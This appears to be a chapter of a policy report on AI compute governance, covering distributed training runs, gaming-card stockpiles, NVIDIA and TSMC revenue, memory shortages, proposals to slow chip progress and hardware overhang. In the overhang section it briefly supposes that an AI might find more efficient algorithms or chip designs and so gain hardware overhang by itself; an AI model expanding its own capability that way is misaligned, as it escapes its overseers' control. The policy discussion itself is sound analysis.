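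Few gamers could have joined, because participants needed a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, a 200-megabit connection and at least 80 gigabytes of RAM. In the Steam survey, 79% of computers had either 16 or 32 gigabytes of RAM. The typical outside machine had 504 gigabytes, which suggests a server more than a gaming computer. Requests to join came from only 612 internet addresses, and two-thirds of those were never admitted because places were limited.

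The largest training runs conducted over the internet had grown about twentyfold a year in computation since 2020, compared with fivefold for leading models. Epoch AI nevertheless doubted in December 2025 that internet runs would catch up this decade, because their organizers would struggle to gather enough hardware. To keep growing twentyfold a year, the largest internet run would have to reach about 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2026, some 20 times more than Covenant-72B. Even slower growth could matter for a treaty that exempts small groups of chips, because several exempt groups could secretly share one large training run, as Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

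### A warehouse of gaming cards

A determined government could buy gaming cards and connect them with fast links in its own data centers. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group, examined whether China might do this. Before GPT-5's release in 2025, IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* set out three scenarios through 2035:

- In the baseline scenario, Chinese buyers import cards legally but avoid buying so many that the United States tightens its controls.
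- In the massive investment scenario, they spend heavily and keep broad access to the market. IAPS considers this implausible and treats it as an upper limit.
- In the improved enforcement scenario, they have less legal access and also rely on smuggling.

IAPS concluded that a well-funded effort could collect hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards within ten years, and that better enforcement could cut that number by about two-thirds. It already had evidence of smaller efforts, including reports that Chinese workshops had added memory to gaming cards or rebuilt them for data centers. It considered the driver license and other practical problems manageable.

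IAPS estimated that the stockpile would be enough to match GPT-4 quickly and, within five years, to train a model with the computing power it expected GPT-5 to need. The estimate looks reasonable in hindsight, since Epoch AI tentatively puts GPT-5's training at 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about three times GPT-4's. Running at a fifth of their peak speed, roughly the rate achieved in training Pluralis-8B, 100,000 RTX 5090s would need 58 days for GPT-4's training, six months for GPT-5's and almost four years for Grok 4's.

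China's push for domestic chips has made a stockpile of gaming cards less likely. IAPS expected the decision to stockpile to depend mainly on whether Chinese companies could get good chips at home. The US and Chinese governments now each block some of the fastest gaming cards, so a buyer who obeyed both would have to use cards such as the RTX 5080, which has only 16 gigabytes of memory. IAPS also expected a stockpile to provide at most about a fifth as much computing power as China's own AI chips.

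IAPS found that gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-center GPUs and offered three to six times as much theoretical performance per dollar. But it estimated that data-center GPUs would train large models about three times as fast as gaming cards in 2025 and five times as fast by 2035. The gap in rated performance is already growing faster than that. Measured by TPP, the H100 scores 3 times as high as the RTX 4090, the B200 scores 5 times as high as the RTX 5090, and NVIDIA's 2026 Rubin chip about 20 times as high. Actual training speeds probably differ less, because memory and the links between chips also limit them.

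If a gaming card costs a tenth as much as a data-center GPU and trains a third as fast, it provides 3.3 times as much training per dollar. At a fifth of the speed, it provides twice as much, and at a tenth the advantage disappears. Rising card prices and the extra servers, cabling and electricity for so many cards would eliminate the advantage before the speed fell to a tenth.

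## AI demand comes to direct the chip industry, 2020 to 2026

In 2020, gaming was still NVIDIA's largest business, and phone chips were the largest business at the chip manufacturer TSMC. By late 2026, data centers provided more than 90% of NVIDIA's revenue, and TSMC earned three times as much from high-performance processors as from phone chips. Memory makers had also promised much of their output to data centers, which made phones, personal computers and game consoles more expensive.

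### Games become a small part of NVIDIA

NVIDIA's fiscal years end in January, so fiscal 2021 covers most of 2020. The table gives revenue in billions of dollars, from NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2022 Results*, its *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2025 Results*, and the company's results for fiscal 2023 and fiscal 2026:

| Fiscal year | Gaming | Data center | Gaming as a share of all revenue |
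|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 7.8 | 6.7 | 47% |
| 2022 | 12.5 | 10.6 | 46% |
| 2023 | 9.1 | 15.0 | 34% |
| 2024 | 10.4 | 47.5 | 17% |
| 2025 | 11.4 | 115.2 | 9% |
| 2026 | 16.0 | 193.7 | 7% |

Data-center revenue first overtook gaming revenue in fiscal 2023, partly because gaming revenue fell. ChatGPT came out near the end of that fiscal year, and most of the growth in data-center revenue followed. Gaming revenue still doubled over the period, but its share shrank because data-center revenue grew 29-fold.

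NVIDIA spent $18.5 billion on research and development in fiscal 2026, more than its revenue from games. Gamers once paid for most of the chip development that AI researchers benefited from, but data-center customers now pay for most of it, and gamers benefit from some of the results.

In the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, data centers brought in $107.6 billion of NVIDIA's $115.8 billion revenue. According to Our World in Data's *NVIDIA's quarterly revenue by market segment* (2026), NVIDIA stopped reporting gaming separately in the spring and now combines it with professional graphics, cars and other products as "Edge Computing," which brought in the other $8.2 billion.

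NVIDIA also reserves supplies far in advance. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the third quarter of fiscal 2027, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). TSMC would need about two years to earn $390 billion from all its customers at its current rate, although NVIDIA's commitments presumably also cover memory and other parts.

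### Phones and AI at TSMC

TSMC groups its revenue by type of product. The 2020 column shows an average quarter. The 2025 total comes from TSMC (2025), and the 2026 figures come from an investor call transcript in 张's *台积电法说会* (2026).

| | Average quarter of 2020 | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $11.4 billion | $33.1 billion | $46.7 billion |
| Smartphones | 48%, or $5.5 billion | 30%, or $9.9 billion | 21%, or $9.8 billion |
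| High-performance computing | 33%, or $3.8 billion | 57%, or $18.9 billion | 68%, or $31.8 billion |

Phone revenue hardly changed in the last year, so high-performance computing accounted for almost all of TSMC's growth. Besides AI chips, this category includes processors for personal computers and game consoles, according to 3DTested's *TSMC posts record quarter results*. But sales of those products were weak in 2026, so most of the increase must have come from data centers.

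Phone makers are still early customers for each new process node. TSMC began mass production of its 2-nanometer process in late 2025, and its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors that both phones and AI were driving demand for it. NVIDIA's Rubin chip uses the older 3-nanometer process.

Chipmakers start with phones partly because a new process produces more defects, and defects spoil a larger proportion of large chips. Suppose a wafer has an average of 0.2 defects per square centimeter, scattered at random. About 82% of one-square-centimeter phone chips would have no defects, compared with 20% of eight-square-centimeter AI chips. Designers can switch off some faulty parts of a large chip, but they still gain by waiting for the process to improve. Phone companies therefore help to pay for the early, unreliable period of a process that AI companies later use on a larger scale.

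AI demand has had a clearer effect on the 3-nanometer process, which provided 33% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026. TSMC used to stop expanding a process once it reached its target capacity. It is now equipping or building 3-nanometer factories in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan, and it has decided to add another in Taiwan. It is also converting 5-nanometer equipment to make 3-nanometer chips. The conversion could leave less capacity for NVIDIA's current gaming cards, which use a process from the 5-nanometer family.

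AI companies are the main customers for advanced packaging such as CoWoS. TSMC already makes packages five times the largest area a lithography machine can print at once, and it is developing versions 9 and 14 times that area.

TSMC plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on factories and equipment in 2026, up from about $17 billion in 2020. It can pay for this from its own sales. In the third quarter, it invested 443 billion of the roughly 920 billion New Taiwan dollars in cash that its operations brought in. High-performance computing provides two-thirds of revenue, so buyers of those chips are now the largest source of money for new process nodes. TSMC also sends staff to check the construction and power supply of American data centers before it expands.

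### Why a gigabyte of HBM uses more silicon

DRAM is the working memory of phones, computers and servers. Manufacturers make HBM and ordinary DRAM on the same kind of wafer, so increasing the output of one usually reduces the output of the other.

An HBM chip stores less per square millimeter than an ordinary memory chip because it needs space for many more data lines and for thousands of vertical connections that carry data through the stack. Stacking the chips causes further losses. If each layer of a 12-layer stack bonds correctly 98% of the time, only 78% of the stacks work. Micron told investors in 2024 that HBM then took about three times as much wafer capacity per gigabyte as DDR5, the ordinary memory in new computers.

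Suppose a company uses all its wafers for DDR5 and makes 100 units of memory. If it moves 20% of the wafers to HBM, it makes 80 units of DDR5 and about 7 of HBM. Total output falls by 13% although the company uses the same number of wafers.

Demand for ordinary memory also contributes to the shortage. According to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, the research firm Counterpoint estimates that global DRAM revenue rose 369% in the third quarter of 2026 from a year earlier, to almost $200 billion. HBM revenue only about doubled, so its share of the total fell. Counterpoint attributes much of the demand for ordinary memory to AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools and so need ordinary servers as well as AI accelerators.

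The amount of memory shipped rose only about 4%. If this is also a year-on-year figure, the average price rose about 4.5 times. Counterpoint puts that average at $1.90 per gigabit and expects the newest HBM to approach $4. By Micron's ratio, the wafer area for one gigabit of HBM could hold three gigabits of ordinary memory, worth about $5.70 at the average price. Memory makers may therefore earn more per wafer from ordinary servers than from AI accelerators. A limit on HBM alone would leave much of the competition for memory in place.

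### Reserved output and slow factories

Long-term contracts make the shortage worse for small buyers. Memory companies used to negotiate prices every few months. *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market* (Burke, Williams and Thang, 2026) describes how they now sign three- to five-year contracts with their largest customers. Samsung planned to commit 60% to 70% of its capacity to such contracts and had already signed with its five largest data-center customers. Micron's 16 contracts covered only 20% of its DRAM, but it expected such agreements to eventually provide at least half of its revenue.

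Changes in demand mostly affect buyers without contracts. If a company reserves 65 of every 100 units for contract customers, and those customers then take 10% more, they receive 71.5 units. That cuts everyone else's supply by 19%, from 35 units to 28.5.

Burke and colleagues see the contracts as an attempt to keep prices high by ending the industry's regular slumps. Samsung's account is similar but more favorable: longer contracts will make its business more stable. Stability could also encourage companies to build new factories, which are less risky when customers have promised to buy their output.

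New factories will take years to add supply. A manufacturer has to build the cleanrooms, install hundreds of machines and adjust the process until enough chips work. TSMC, for example, had finished building its second Arizona factory by October 2026 but expected to start production there only in the third quarter of 2027. Its newly approved 3-nanometer factory in Taiwan should start production in the first half of 2028. Equipment is also in short supply. According to TechRadar, memory suppliers expect shortages to last into 2028 and beyond.

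Chinese companies are adding some supply. CXMT's share of world DRAM revenue rose six percentage points in a year, to 10%, according to Counterpoint figures that Burke and colleagues cite.

### Higher prices for everyone else

Graphics cards in Germany cost 8.5% more in November 2026 than in October, and DDR5 memory 8.6% more, according to price data in Petrov (2026), *AI Stock Crash*. The increases since 2024 and 2025 are much larger:

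| Product | Earlier price | Price in late 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 16-gigabit DDR5 chip | $8.70 (October 2025) | $48 | TechRadar |
| Cheapest 32-gigabyte DDR5 kit of one type, Germany | €75 (July 2025) | €468 | Petrov |
| Samsung 4-terabyte solid-state drive | $390 (2024) | $1,100 | Burke and colleagues |
| GeForce RTX 5070, US | $549 (list price) | About $900 | Petrov |
| GeForce RTX 5080, US | $999 (list price) | About $2,200 | Petrov |

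The DDR5 chip works out at $3 per gigabit, well above Counterpoint's average of $1.90. Large customers probably pay less under their contracts.

Phone buyers have been affected too. The research firm IDC, which Burke and colleagues quote, forecast that smartphone shipments would fall 16.7% in 2026 and that the average price would rise 27.6% to $581. People would then spend about 6% more in total and get a sixth fewer phones. Samsung is unusual because it makes both memory and phones. It reported a record operating profit for the third quarter, while its phone and network division lost money.

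Laptop shipments fell 15.8% between the second and third quarters, according to the research firm TrendForce in TechPowerUp's *Mounting Finished-Goods Inventories Prompt Some PC OEMs to Adjust Memory Procurement Plans*. Some PC makers had ordered more memory than they needed because they expected prices to rise, and their stocks of it were growing. Even so, TrendForce expected contract prices for PC memory to rise another 13% to 18% in the fourth quarter. Memory makers were tentatively planning to cut supplies to PC makers in 2027, so weaker demand might not bring much relief.

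Microsoft raised Xbox prices by $100 to $150 in August 2026 and stopped selling the model with the most storage. The company said a console's memory and storage cost more than 2.5 times as much as before, and that it expected the cost to double again by fall 2027. Sony had raised PlayStation 5 prices twice within a year, and Nintendo had raised the price of the Switch 2.

There is less evidence about scientific buyers. *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that some manufacturers raised server prices months after customers had signed contracts, and that the cost of ordinary servers with a lot of memory had tripled. The buyers in that report were financial firms, which paid because they valued the computing power. Many scientific simulations need the same kind of server. At triple the price, a university with a fixed grant could buy only a third as many. There are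 no good figures on how much research the higher prices have delayed.

### What suppliers expect

AMD sells processors for personal computers and data centers. On December 1, 2026, its chief technology officer, Mark Papermaster, told investors that the memory shortage would reduce sales of almost all its PC processors in 2027. AMD could then move some of the freed memory to servers, according to IT之家's *AMD预测2027年消费者业务下滑，正好优先保障服务器内存供应* (2026). AMD expected server revenue to double in 2027 and AI chips to grow even faster. Papermaster added that AMD was still committed to the PC market and that some memory suppliers expected shortages to last until 2030.

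On a podcast, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "quite terrible" that so much of the world's limited memory was in personal computers. He later said that people had taken his remarks out of context.

Some suppliers were less certain that prices would keep rising. The chairman of Transcend, which sells memory products, expected prices to level off but thought they were unlikely to fall. TSMC was planning cautiously for 2027 because expensive parts were hurting sales of consumer products.

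### Share prices fall, hardware prices do not

Investors became much less confident in chip companies during the fall of 2026. Closing prices that Petrov compiled from CNBC and Nasdaq show that NVIDIA's shares fell 47.5% between October 6 and November 20. AMD's fell about 36% from their early October high, and Micron's were 51% below their June record. Some of NVIDIA's decline had causes specific to the company, including the resignation of chief executive Jensen Huang and a Reuters report that US regulators were examining possible accounting issues.

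Unlike share prices, which depend on the profits investors expect over many years, memory prices depend on current demand and how much factories can make. AI companies had not cut their orders. NVIDIA's quarterly revenue was still double that of a year earlier, and it forecast a further increase to about $130 billion. Manufacturers also set many memory prices by contract each quarter, and shops take weeks or months to sell stock they bought at earlier prices.

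The first sign of a change was a fall of about 20% during November in the price for immediate delivery of flash memory, the type used in solid-state drives. Shop prices had not yet fallen. A longer decline in share prices could still affect hardware if AI companies found it harder to raise money and had to cancel orders.

### If AI demand slowed

Selective slowing would probably help other buyers in the first few years, mainly through lower prices, but might harm them later by reducing investment in new process nodes.

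If AI demand fell, memory prices could fall within months. Servers and personal computers use many of the same DDR5 chips, and AMD, which plans to move memory from PCs to servers, could do the reverse. Gaming cards became easy to buy in 2022 as Ethereum mining came to an end and demand from miners fell. Unlike the miners, however, AI companies have multi-year contracts. They might insist on receiving the memory they had reserved, resell it or pay to cancel, so some of the benefit could take until the end of the decade to reach other buyers.

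Processor factories would take longer to adjust, because engineers design each chip for a particular process. TSMC can move some capacity between its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometer processes, but packaging lines for HBM would be of little use to makers of gaming cards. A 25% cut in AI orders could free a large amount of capacity. A quarter of TSMC's high-performance computing revenue is about $8 billion every three months, or four-fifths of its revenue from phones. The actual effect would be smaller, because the high-performance computing category also includes processors not used for AI.

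The effect on other buyers would also depend on the kind of limit. A rule that kept AI orders at their 2026 level would not free any existing capacity, but other buyers could use the factories due to open in 2027 and 2028. If the rule covered only AI accelerators, AI companies might keep buying ordinary servers and memory to run agents.

The loss of investment would take longer to affect other computing. TSMC plans to start mass production of A14, the process after its 2-nanometer family, in 2028 and is already preparing capacity for it. A slowdown starting in 2027 might reduce the number of A14 factories, but it would be more likely to delay the processes due after A14 in the early 2030s. The delay would reach gaming cards later still, because they tend to use older processes than phones.

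TSMC's figures give a rough idea of how large the loss might be. In the third quarter of 2026, the company invested $13.8 billion, or 30% of its revenue. If its revenue from high-performance computing halved and it kept investing 30%, it would invest about $9 billion a quarter, or $36 billion a year. It invested about that much in 2022, when it was already developing the 2-nanometer process. Phone chips alone still bring in about $39 billion a year, not far below TSMC's total revenue in 2020.

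New process nodes would therefore probably keep arriving, but more slowly. If factory costs keep rising by 11% a year, $36 billion in 2028 would buy only about half as much as it did in 2022. Much of TSMC's current spending pays for additional factories rather than developing new processes, so the company could cut construction first. Phone makers would still want better chips.

A sudden decline in AI orders would be riskier for other buyers than a gradual one. Memory companies have often cut investment sharply after a slump, which contributed to the next shortage. A gradual decline would give memory companies time to find other customers for the chips from the factories they are now building.

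## Proposals to slow chip progress in general, 2009 to 2026

Slower AI demand could eventually slow the improvement of all chips. A few writers have suggested deliberately slowing chip progress to delay AI. The idea dates from around 2010, when hardly anyone made chips specifically for AI. Such a slowdown would make nearly all computer users worse off, and better chips now account for a fairly small part of AI's growth.

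### Berglas's moratorium

The computer scientist Anthony Berglas proposed a ban on producing faster computers in a 2009 paper that he revised until 2012. Gwern's essay *Slowing Moore's Law* quotes his argument. Berglas expected that, as the field approached AI, a small team of programmers anywhere in the world could complete the last step, and that trying to stop them would be like trying to stop the spread of knowledge. Faster chips, however, can't be made in a garage, because they require large teams, very pure silicon and extremely precise machinery.

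Berglas compared chips to nuclear fuel. Building an atomic bomb is relatively easy for anyone with enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium, but producing the fuel is very hard, so governments control it. He also imagined a safe, affordable car that ran on plutonium, and argued that people would reject it as too dangerous. The comparison is weak in one respect, because hardly anyone has ever needed plutonium, while more than a billion people already used computers. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Berglas later stopped believing that anyone could effectively restrict hardware or otherwise prevent human-level AI.

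### Brain emulation or designed AI

Gwern's essay, written around 2012, asked whether governments could influence which of two kinds of machine intelligence came first. One was whole brain emulation, in which engineers would scan a human brain and simulate it on a computer. The other was AI that researchers design from scratch. The argument has four steps:

1. Emulation needs enormous computing power. Estimates range from 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, for a simulation of groups of neurons, to 10⁴³ FLOP/s, for one that follows single molecules.
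2. Designed AI might need much less, if researchers find algorithms more efficient than the brain's.
3. Slower chip progress would therefore make emulation less likely to come first. Slower progress in software would have the opposite effect, and slowing both might only postpone both.
4. Very few companies can afford the most advanced chip factories, so governments could slow chip progress by regulating those companies.

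People wanted this because many considered emulations untrustworthy and dangerous. Others preferred them. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, suggested speeding up emulation through work on brain scanning, partly because he thought emulations would be easier to keep docile than designed AI.

Events have not followed the essay's second step. About 1,000 H100s can now perform 10¹⁸ operations per second at 16 bits, but nobody has emulated a human brain, so either the lowest estimate is wrong or neuroscience is the main obstacle. Designed AI has advanced much faster and has needed a lot of hardware. A general slowdown starting in 2012 would probably have delayed the kind of AI it was supposed to favor.

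### Would countries cooperate?

*Slowing Moore's Law* discusses policies that range from withdrawing subsidies for chip research, the mildest, to regulation and penalties. It points out that Moore's law has never faced serious opposition, because governments have supported it for decades. It also gives examples of technologies that declined when rulers turned against them, such as ocean-going fleets in Ming China and firearms in Tokugawa Japan.

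Companies might respond to regulation by building many small factories that are harder to supervise. According to the essay, chips cost much more to make in small factories, so this would itself slow progress. A large factory would be hard to hide because it can use 60 megawatts of power and needs miles of pipes for purified water.

Getting countries to agree would be harder than inspecting factories. Any country that kept improving its chips while others stopped would gain an economic and military advantage, and smugglers would supply countries that banned imports. Governments have had great difficulty agreeing to cut carbon emissions for similar reasons. According to the essay, China was very unlikely to join, since its government depends on economic growth and regards many international agreements as biased against it. Governments have since moved further from restraint, spending billions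 of dollars on domestic chip industries (Fortune, 2025).

Supporters of a slowdown can point out that many people expected nuclear weapons to spread to most countries, but the weapons did not. A country that broke a chip agreement would also face a harder task than one building a bomb, because it would have to advance beyond the best existing technology without foreign suppliers, while a new nuclear state only has to repeat what the United States did in 1945.

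The Non-Proliferation Treaty suited the most powerful states because it allowed five countries to keep their nuclear weapons, but a chip agreement would require the largest sacrifice from the countries that lead the industry. A country that wanted AI might not need to break the agreement, because it could buy more of the chips already available.

### What everyone else would lose

*Slowing Moore's Law* predicts that a general slowdown would keep the price of computing power high, which would hurt poor countries and hold back small processors built into other products. "Poverty kills," it says, "and any delay in economic growth also kills." It adds that such a policy would need a very strong justification, which the paper does not try to provide.

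Suppose price-performance would normally double every two years, and regulation stretches this to four. After ten years, a laboratory with a fixed budget could buy 5.7 times as much computing power as at the start, instead of 32 times. A family that can afford a phone only when its price halves would wait four years instead of two.

A freeze on new process nodes would affect some products much less. The historian Chris Miller told EconoFact (2025) that cars, dishwashers and medical devices depend on semiconductors, but many of these chips come from old nodes. They would remain available at about the same price.

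In *Putting Speed Limits on Silicon Chips*, Burns (2024) argues that limiting transistor density would benefit the public even if AI posed no danger. Burns expects a limit to reduce energy use, lower costs and open the industry to new companies. The energy argument is doubtful, because Burns also reports that computations per kilowatt-hour doubled about every 1.6 years from 1946 to 2009 and attributes this improvement to denser transistors. A density limit would therefore remove a major source of efficiency gains, and would save energy only if people did less computing.

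### Bostrom on hardware progress

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) concludes that faster hardware progress is probably not good for the world. *Superintelligence 27*, a summary for an online reading group, lists the reasons. Better hardware brings machine intelligence sooner and lets developers succeed by brute force, with less understanding of what they have built. It also gives a better chance to small projects, which Bostrom expects to be less careful about safety.

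He acknowledges that hardware has had great benefits, including the internet, but suggests that existing computers may already be good enough for most communication and debate. In the same summary, Kenzi Amodei replies that people in the 1800s or the 1960s could have said the same about their machines, and that progress has repeatedly been useful in ways nobody foresaw.

Bostrom's conclusion also depends on taking an impersonal perspective, which gives weight to people who might live in the future. Someone who cares only about people alive today has more reason to want fast progress, since advanced technology might save some of them from dying of disease or old age.

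### How much AI growth comes from better chips

A general slowdown can delay AI only as far as AI depends on better chips. Developers can also spend more money or write better software. Epoch AI combines hardware and software in a measure called effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain from better software

A tenfold efficiency gain means developers need a tenth as much computation to reach the same capability. Training compute is the product of price-performance and spending. These factors multiply, so the simplest way to compare them is to count how many times each one doubles.

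Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts growth in training compute at 5 times a year and growth in the price-performance of AI chips at 1.49 times. Dividing 5 by 1.49 leaves about 3.4 for spending, close to Epoch AI's separate estimate that training costs rise 3.5 times a year. Its best guess for software is 10 times a year:

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Doublings per year | Share of doublings |
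|---|---|---|---|
| Better price-performance | 1.49 times | 0.6 | 10% |
| More spending | 3.4 times | 1.7 | 31% |
| Better software | 10 times | 3.3 | 59% |
| Effective compute | 50 times | 5.6 | 100% |

The software figure is very uncertain. Epoch AI gives an 80% chance that it lies between 2× and 50× a year. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated about 3× a year from the falling price of running open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its much higher estimate by tracking the least computation any model needed to reach a given score. Across Epoch AI's range, better chips provide between 7% and 17% of the doublings.

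Better chips account for a larger share of growth in hardware alone. If total AI compute doubles every 7 months and price-performance every 2 years, compute doubles 3.4 times in two years, and better chips supply one of those doublings. The 7-month figure matches Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 3.3-fold annual growth since 2022. Epoch AI's newer doubling times are 9 months for the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter and 1.7 years for price-performance. By those figures, better chips supply about 1.2 of the 2.7 doublings in two years, or 44%.

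This share varies greatly from year to year. Epoch AI's sales data show spending on AI chips of about $39 billion in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025. Spending tripled in 2024 while price-performance improved by only 23%, so better chips supplied about 15% of the doublings that year. In 2025 they supplied about 57%, because spending rose by 63% and price-performance by 91% as NVIDIA's Blackwell chips replaced the H100.

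### Three complications

Better chips do not always need a new process node. TSMC makes the H100 and the Blackwell chips on closely related 4-nanometer processes, so a freeze on new nodes in 2023 would have prevented very little of the improvement in 2025. Much of it came from changes in design, including faster arithmetic on numbers stored in fewer bits. To stop improvements like these, governments would have to regulate chip design as well as factories.

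Chip progress may also matter more than its share suggests, because some software improvements work better at a larger scale. Epoch AI describes an experiment in which the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older type of network at 10¹⁵ FLOP of training and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If this pattern is common, slower growth in computing power would also reduce the gains from software. However, the experiment used tiny models, and its results may not hold for the largest ones.

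A limit on the number of chips would be stronger than a limit on their quality, but AI companies would be among the last affected. Wiblin reports in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that the number of machines that print the most advanced chips was growing by only 20% a year. Demand for AI was growing much faster, and the price of renting an H100 rose by 50% between December 2025 and July 2026. If governments stopped factories from expanding, AI companies paying such prices could outbid phone and computer makers for the existing capacity.

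### From research to chips in use

Any slowdown in chip research would take years to affect AI developers. TSMC began mass production at 3 nanometers in late 2022, but NVIDIA's first data-center GPU to use that process, Rubin, came out in 2026. If limits on research began in 2027, they would mostly delay the processes due in the early 2030s, as a fall in investment would. If AI chips again adopted new processes more than three years after mass production began, developers would notice little before the mid-2030s.

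New designs also take time to spread after their release. Epoch AI found that AI developers took three to four years to adopt new number formats widely, and it estimates that a one-gigawatt data center takes about two years to build. Older chips remain useful in the meantime. According to Epoch AI, at past rates of growth, a generation of NVIDIA chips falls below half of the company's total installed computing power only about four years after its introduction.

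### Hardware overhang

A second argument for slowing chip progress is that it could make the arrival of powerful AI less sudden. Hardware overhang is computing power that builds up while something holds AI development back, and that developers could use at once when the restraint ends. In the original version of the idea, the restraint is a lack of good software. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* describes a situation where there is enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems before anyone has written the software for one.

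Sandberg and Carl Shulman presented this argument at a conference in 2010. Suppose the hardware to run one human-level AI costs $1 billion in 2030. If the software is ready that year, a project with $1 billion can run one copy and needs more chips to grow further. If the software takes until 2040 and price-performance doubles every two years, the same money buys enough hardware to run 32 copies on the first day. If price-performance doubles every four years, it buys enough for between five and six. Slower chip progress therefore shrinks the overhang even if the software is ready on the same date.

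Sandberg mentioned deliberately slowing Moore's law as one possible precaution against a late, sudden breakthrough. He doubted that anyone would adopt it, since few people would see such a breakthrough coming.

If governments stopped AI training runs from growing for a few years but did not restrict chip makers, the first run after the pause could be much bigger than the last one before it, because chips would keep improving. After three years of improvement at 49% a year, each dollar would buy 3.3 times as much computing power. If companies also kept buying more chips to run existing models, and total sales of computing power kept growing at the current 2.5 times a year, quarterly sales would be almost 16 times as large. Without a pause, training runs would have grown 125-fold over the same period, so AI would still be behind its earlier trend, but people would have less time to adjust to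 each step.

If governments also halved the rate at which price-performance doubles, a dollar would buy only 1.8 times as much computing after three years. A slowdown in chip progress could therefore complement a pause in training.

The size of the overhang a pause creates depends on how the pause ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* asks whether a laboratory would catch up with its old trend or only resume its old rate of growth, and whether governments would lift the limits suddenly or gradually. Lifting them gradually could prevent most of the jump. A separate reply on AI Impacts' blog argues that many technologies would not develop an overhang, because their progress depends mainly on research into the technology itself. AI may be an exception, since computing power keeps getting cheaper whether or not anyone trains larger models.

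Progress lost in chips themselves might not return so quickly. *Slowing Moore's Law* gives the example of hard drives after the 2011 floods in Thailand interrupted production. The storage company Backblaze had been paying about 4 cents per gigabyte and did not get that price again for two years. Its costs then fell more slowly than before the floods. The industry was also merging into three companies, so the floods may not explain the slower decline, but there was no sign of a rapid catch-up.

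### The case against relying on overhang

Some people have argued for developing AI quickly to avoid a hardware overhang. They reason that if developers always use most of the available hardware for their best models, they cannot suddenly run thousands of copies when they discover something new. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, rejects this argument because an AI that at first needed a large share of the world's computers might find more efficient algorithms or chip designs, and so create an overhang itself.

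Training can also create a hardware overhang, and developing AI faster would not prevent it. A model using a trillion parameters per token would need about 2 × 10¹² operations to generate each one. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at a tenth of its peak speed could therefore produce five million tokens per second. At 50 tokens per second for each copy, the hardware that trained the model could run 100,000 copies as soon as training finished.

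If Anyone Builds It also points out that Sam Altman cited the overhang in 2023 as a reason for OpenAI to move fast, then tried to build far more computing hardware. Anyone who took the overhang argument seriously would want chip production to grow slowly, but few AI companies have asked for that.

### When a general slowdown could matter

People who expect powerful AI before the early 2030s have almost no reason to support slowing chip progress in general. The chips for that period already exist or are close to production, and more spending and better software would provide most of the remaining growth.

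Chip progress matters more if AI takes longer to develop, because spending cannot keep growing at its present rate. Wiblin puts AI companies' investment at about $600 billion in 2026. Growing by about 68% a year, the rate implied by Epoch AI's figures for chip sales, it would reach $8 trillion in 2031.

Suppose spending stops growing and powerful AI still needs 1,000 times as much effective compute. If software becomes 3 times as efficient each year and chip price-performance improves 1.49-fold, reaching that level takes 4.6 years, and stopping all chip progress would extend this to 6.3. If software becomes only 1.5 times as efficient each year, the same freeze would extend the wait from 8.6 years to 17. A general slowdown would therefore delay AI most when AI is already progressing slowly, but in that case it would also have to last longest and would harm other chip users most.

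Someone who thinks missing ideas are the main obstacle to powerful AI could support slower chips for a different reason. Even if the slowdown did not postpone the breakthrough, it would leave less unused hardware available when the breakthrough came. If powerful AI arrives by 2030, phone buyers, scientists and poor countries would bear most of the harm from the slowdown after the AI it was meant to delay had arrived.

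## Proposals to limit AI computing alone, 2019 to 2026

Slowing all chips would harm nearly every computer user, so most recent proposals cover only the computing that trains and runs large AI models. They assume governments can tell this computing apart from the rest. Governments can largely do this for gaming computers today. Scientific centers are harder to exempt, because many buy the same chips as AI companies and link them the same way.

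### A small share of all chips

Sastry and colleagues estimate that AI chips for data centers made up less than 1% of the advanced chips (7 nanometers or below) produced in 2022, and about 1 in 400,000 of all chips. A rule covering only these chips would therefore leave almost all others unaffected. Governments can also control chips more easily than the other ingredients of AI, because anyone can copy an algorithm or a trained model, whereas sellers can withhold chips and inspectors can count them.

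Cost also separates large AI projects from ordinary users. At the rental price and efficiency that Sastry and colleagues assume, 10²⁶ operations on H100s would have cost about $520 million in 2024, more than any gamer or university laboratory spends.

AI chips have probably grown as a share of all chips since 2022, and counting chips understates their economic importance. TSMC now earns most of its revenue from high-performance processors, so a rule that applied to only one in every 400,000 chips could still remove much of the money that pays for new factories.

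### Chip, cluster or use

A rule can define AI chips by their specifications, as US export rules do with total processing performance (TPP). The seller checks the chip once, and nobody has to monitor how the buyer uses it. But a weather center that wants H100s needs the same permission as an AI laboratory, even if it never trains a model.

A rule can instead apply only to clusters, or groups of linked chips, above a certain size. Its effect on science depends on that threshold. A US executive order of October 2023, rescinded in January 2025, set reporting rules for data centers that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s at 16 bits. A weather center with 2,000 H100s would have fallen far below this threshold, but it would far exceed the threshold of 16 H100s in one draft treaty.

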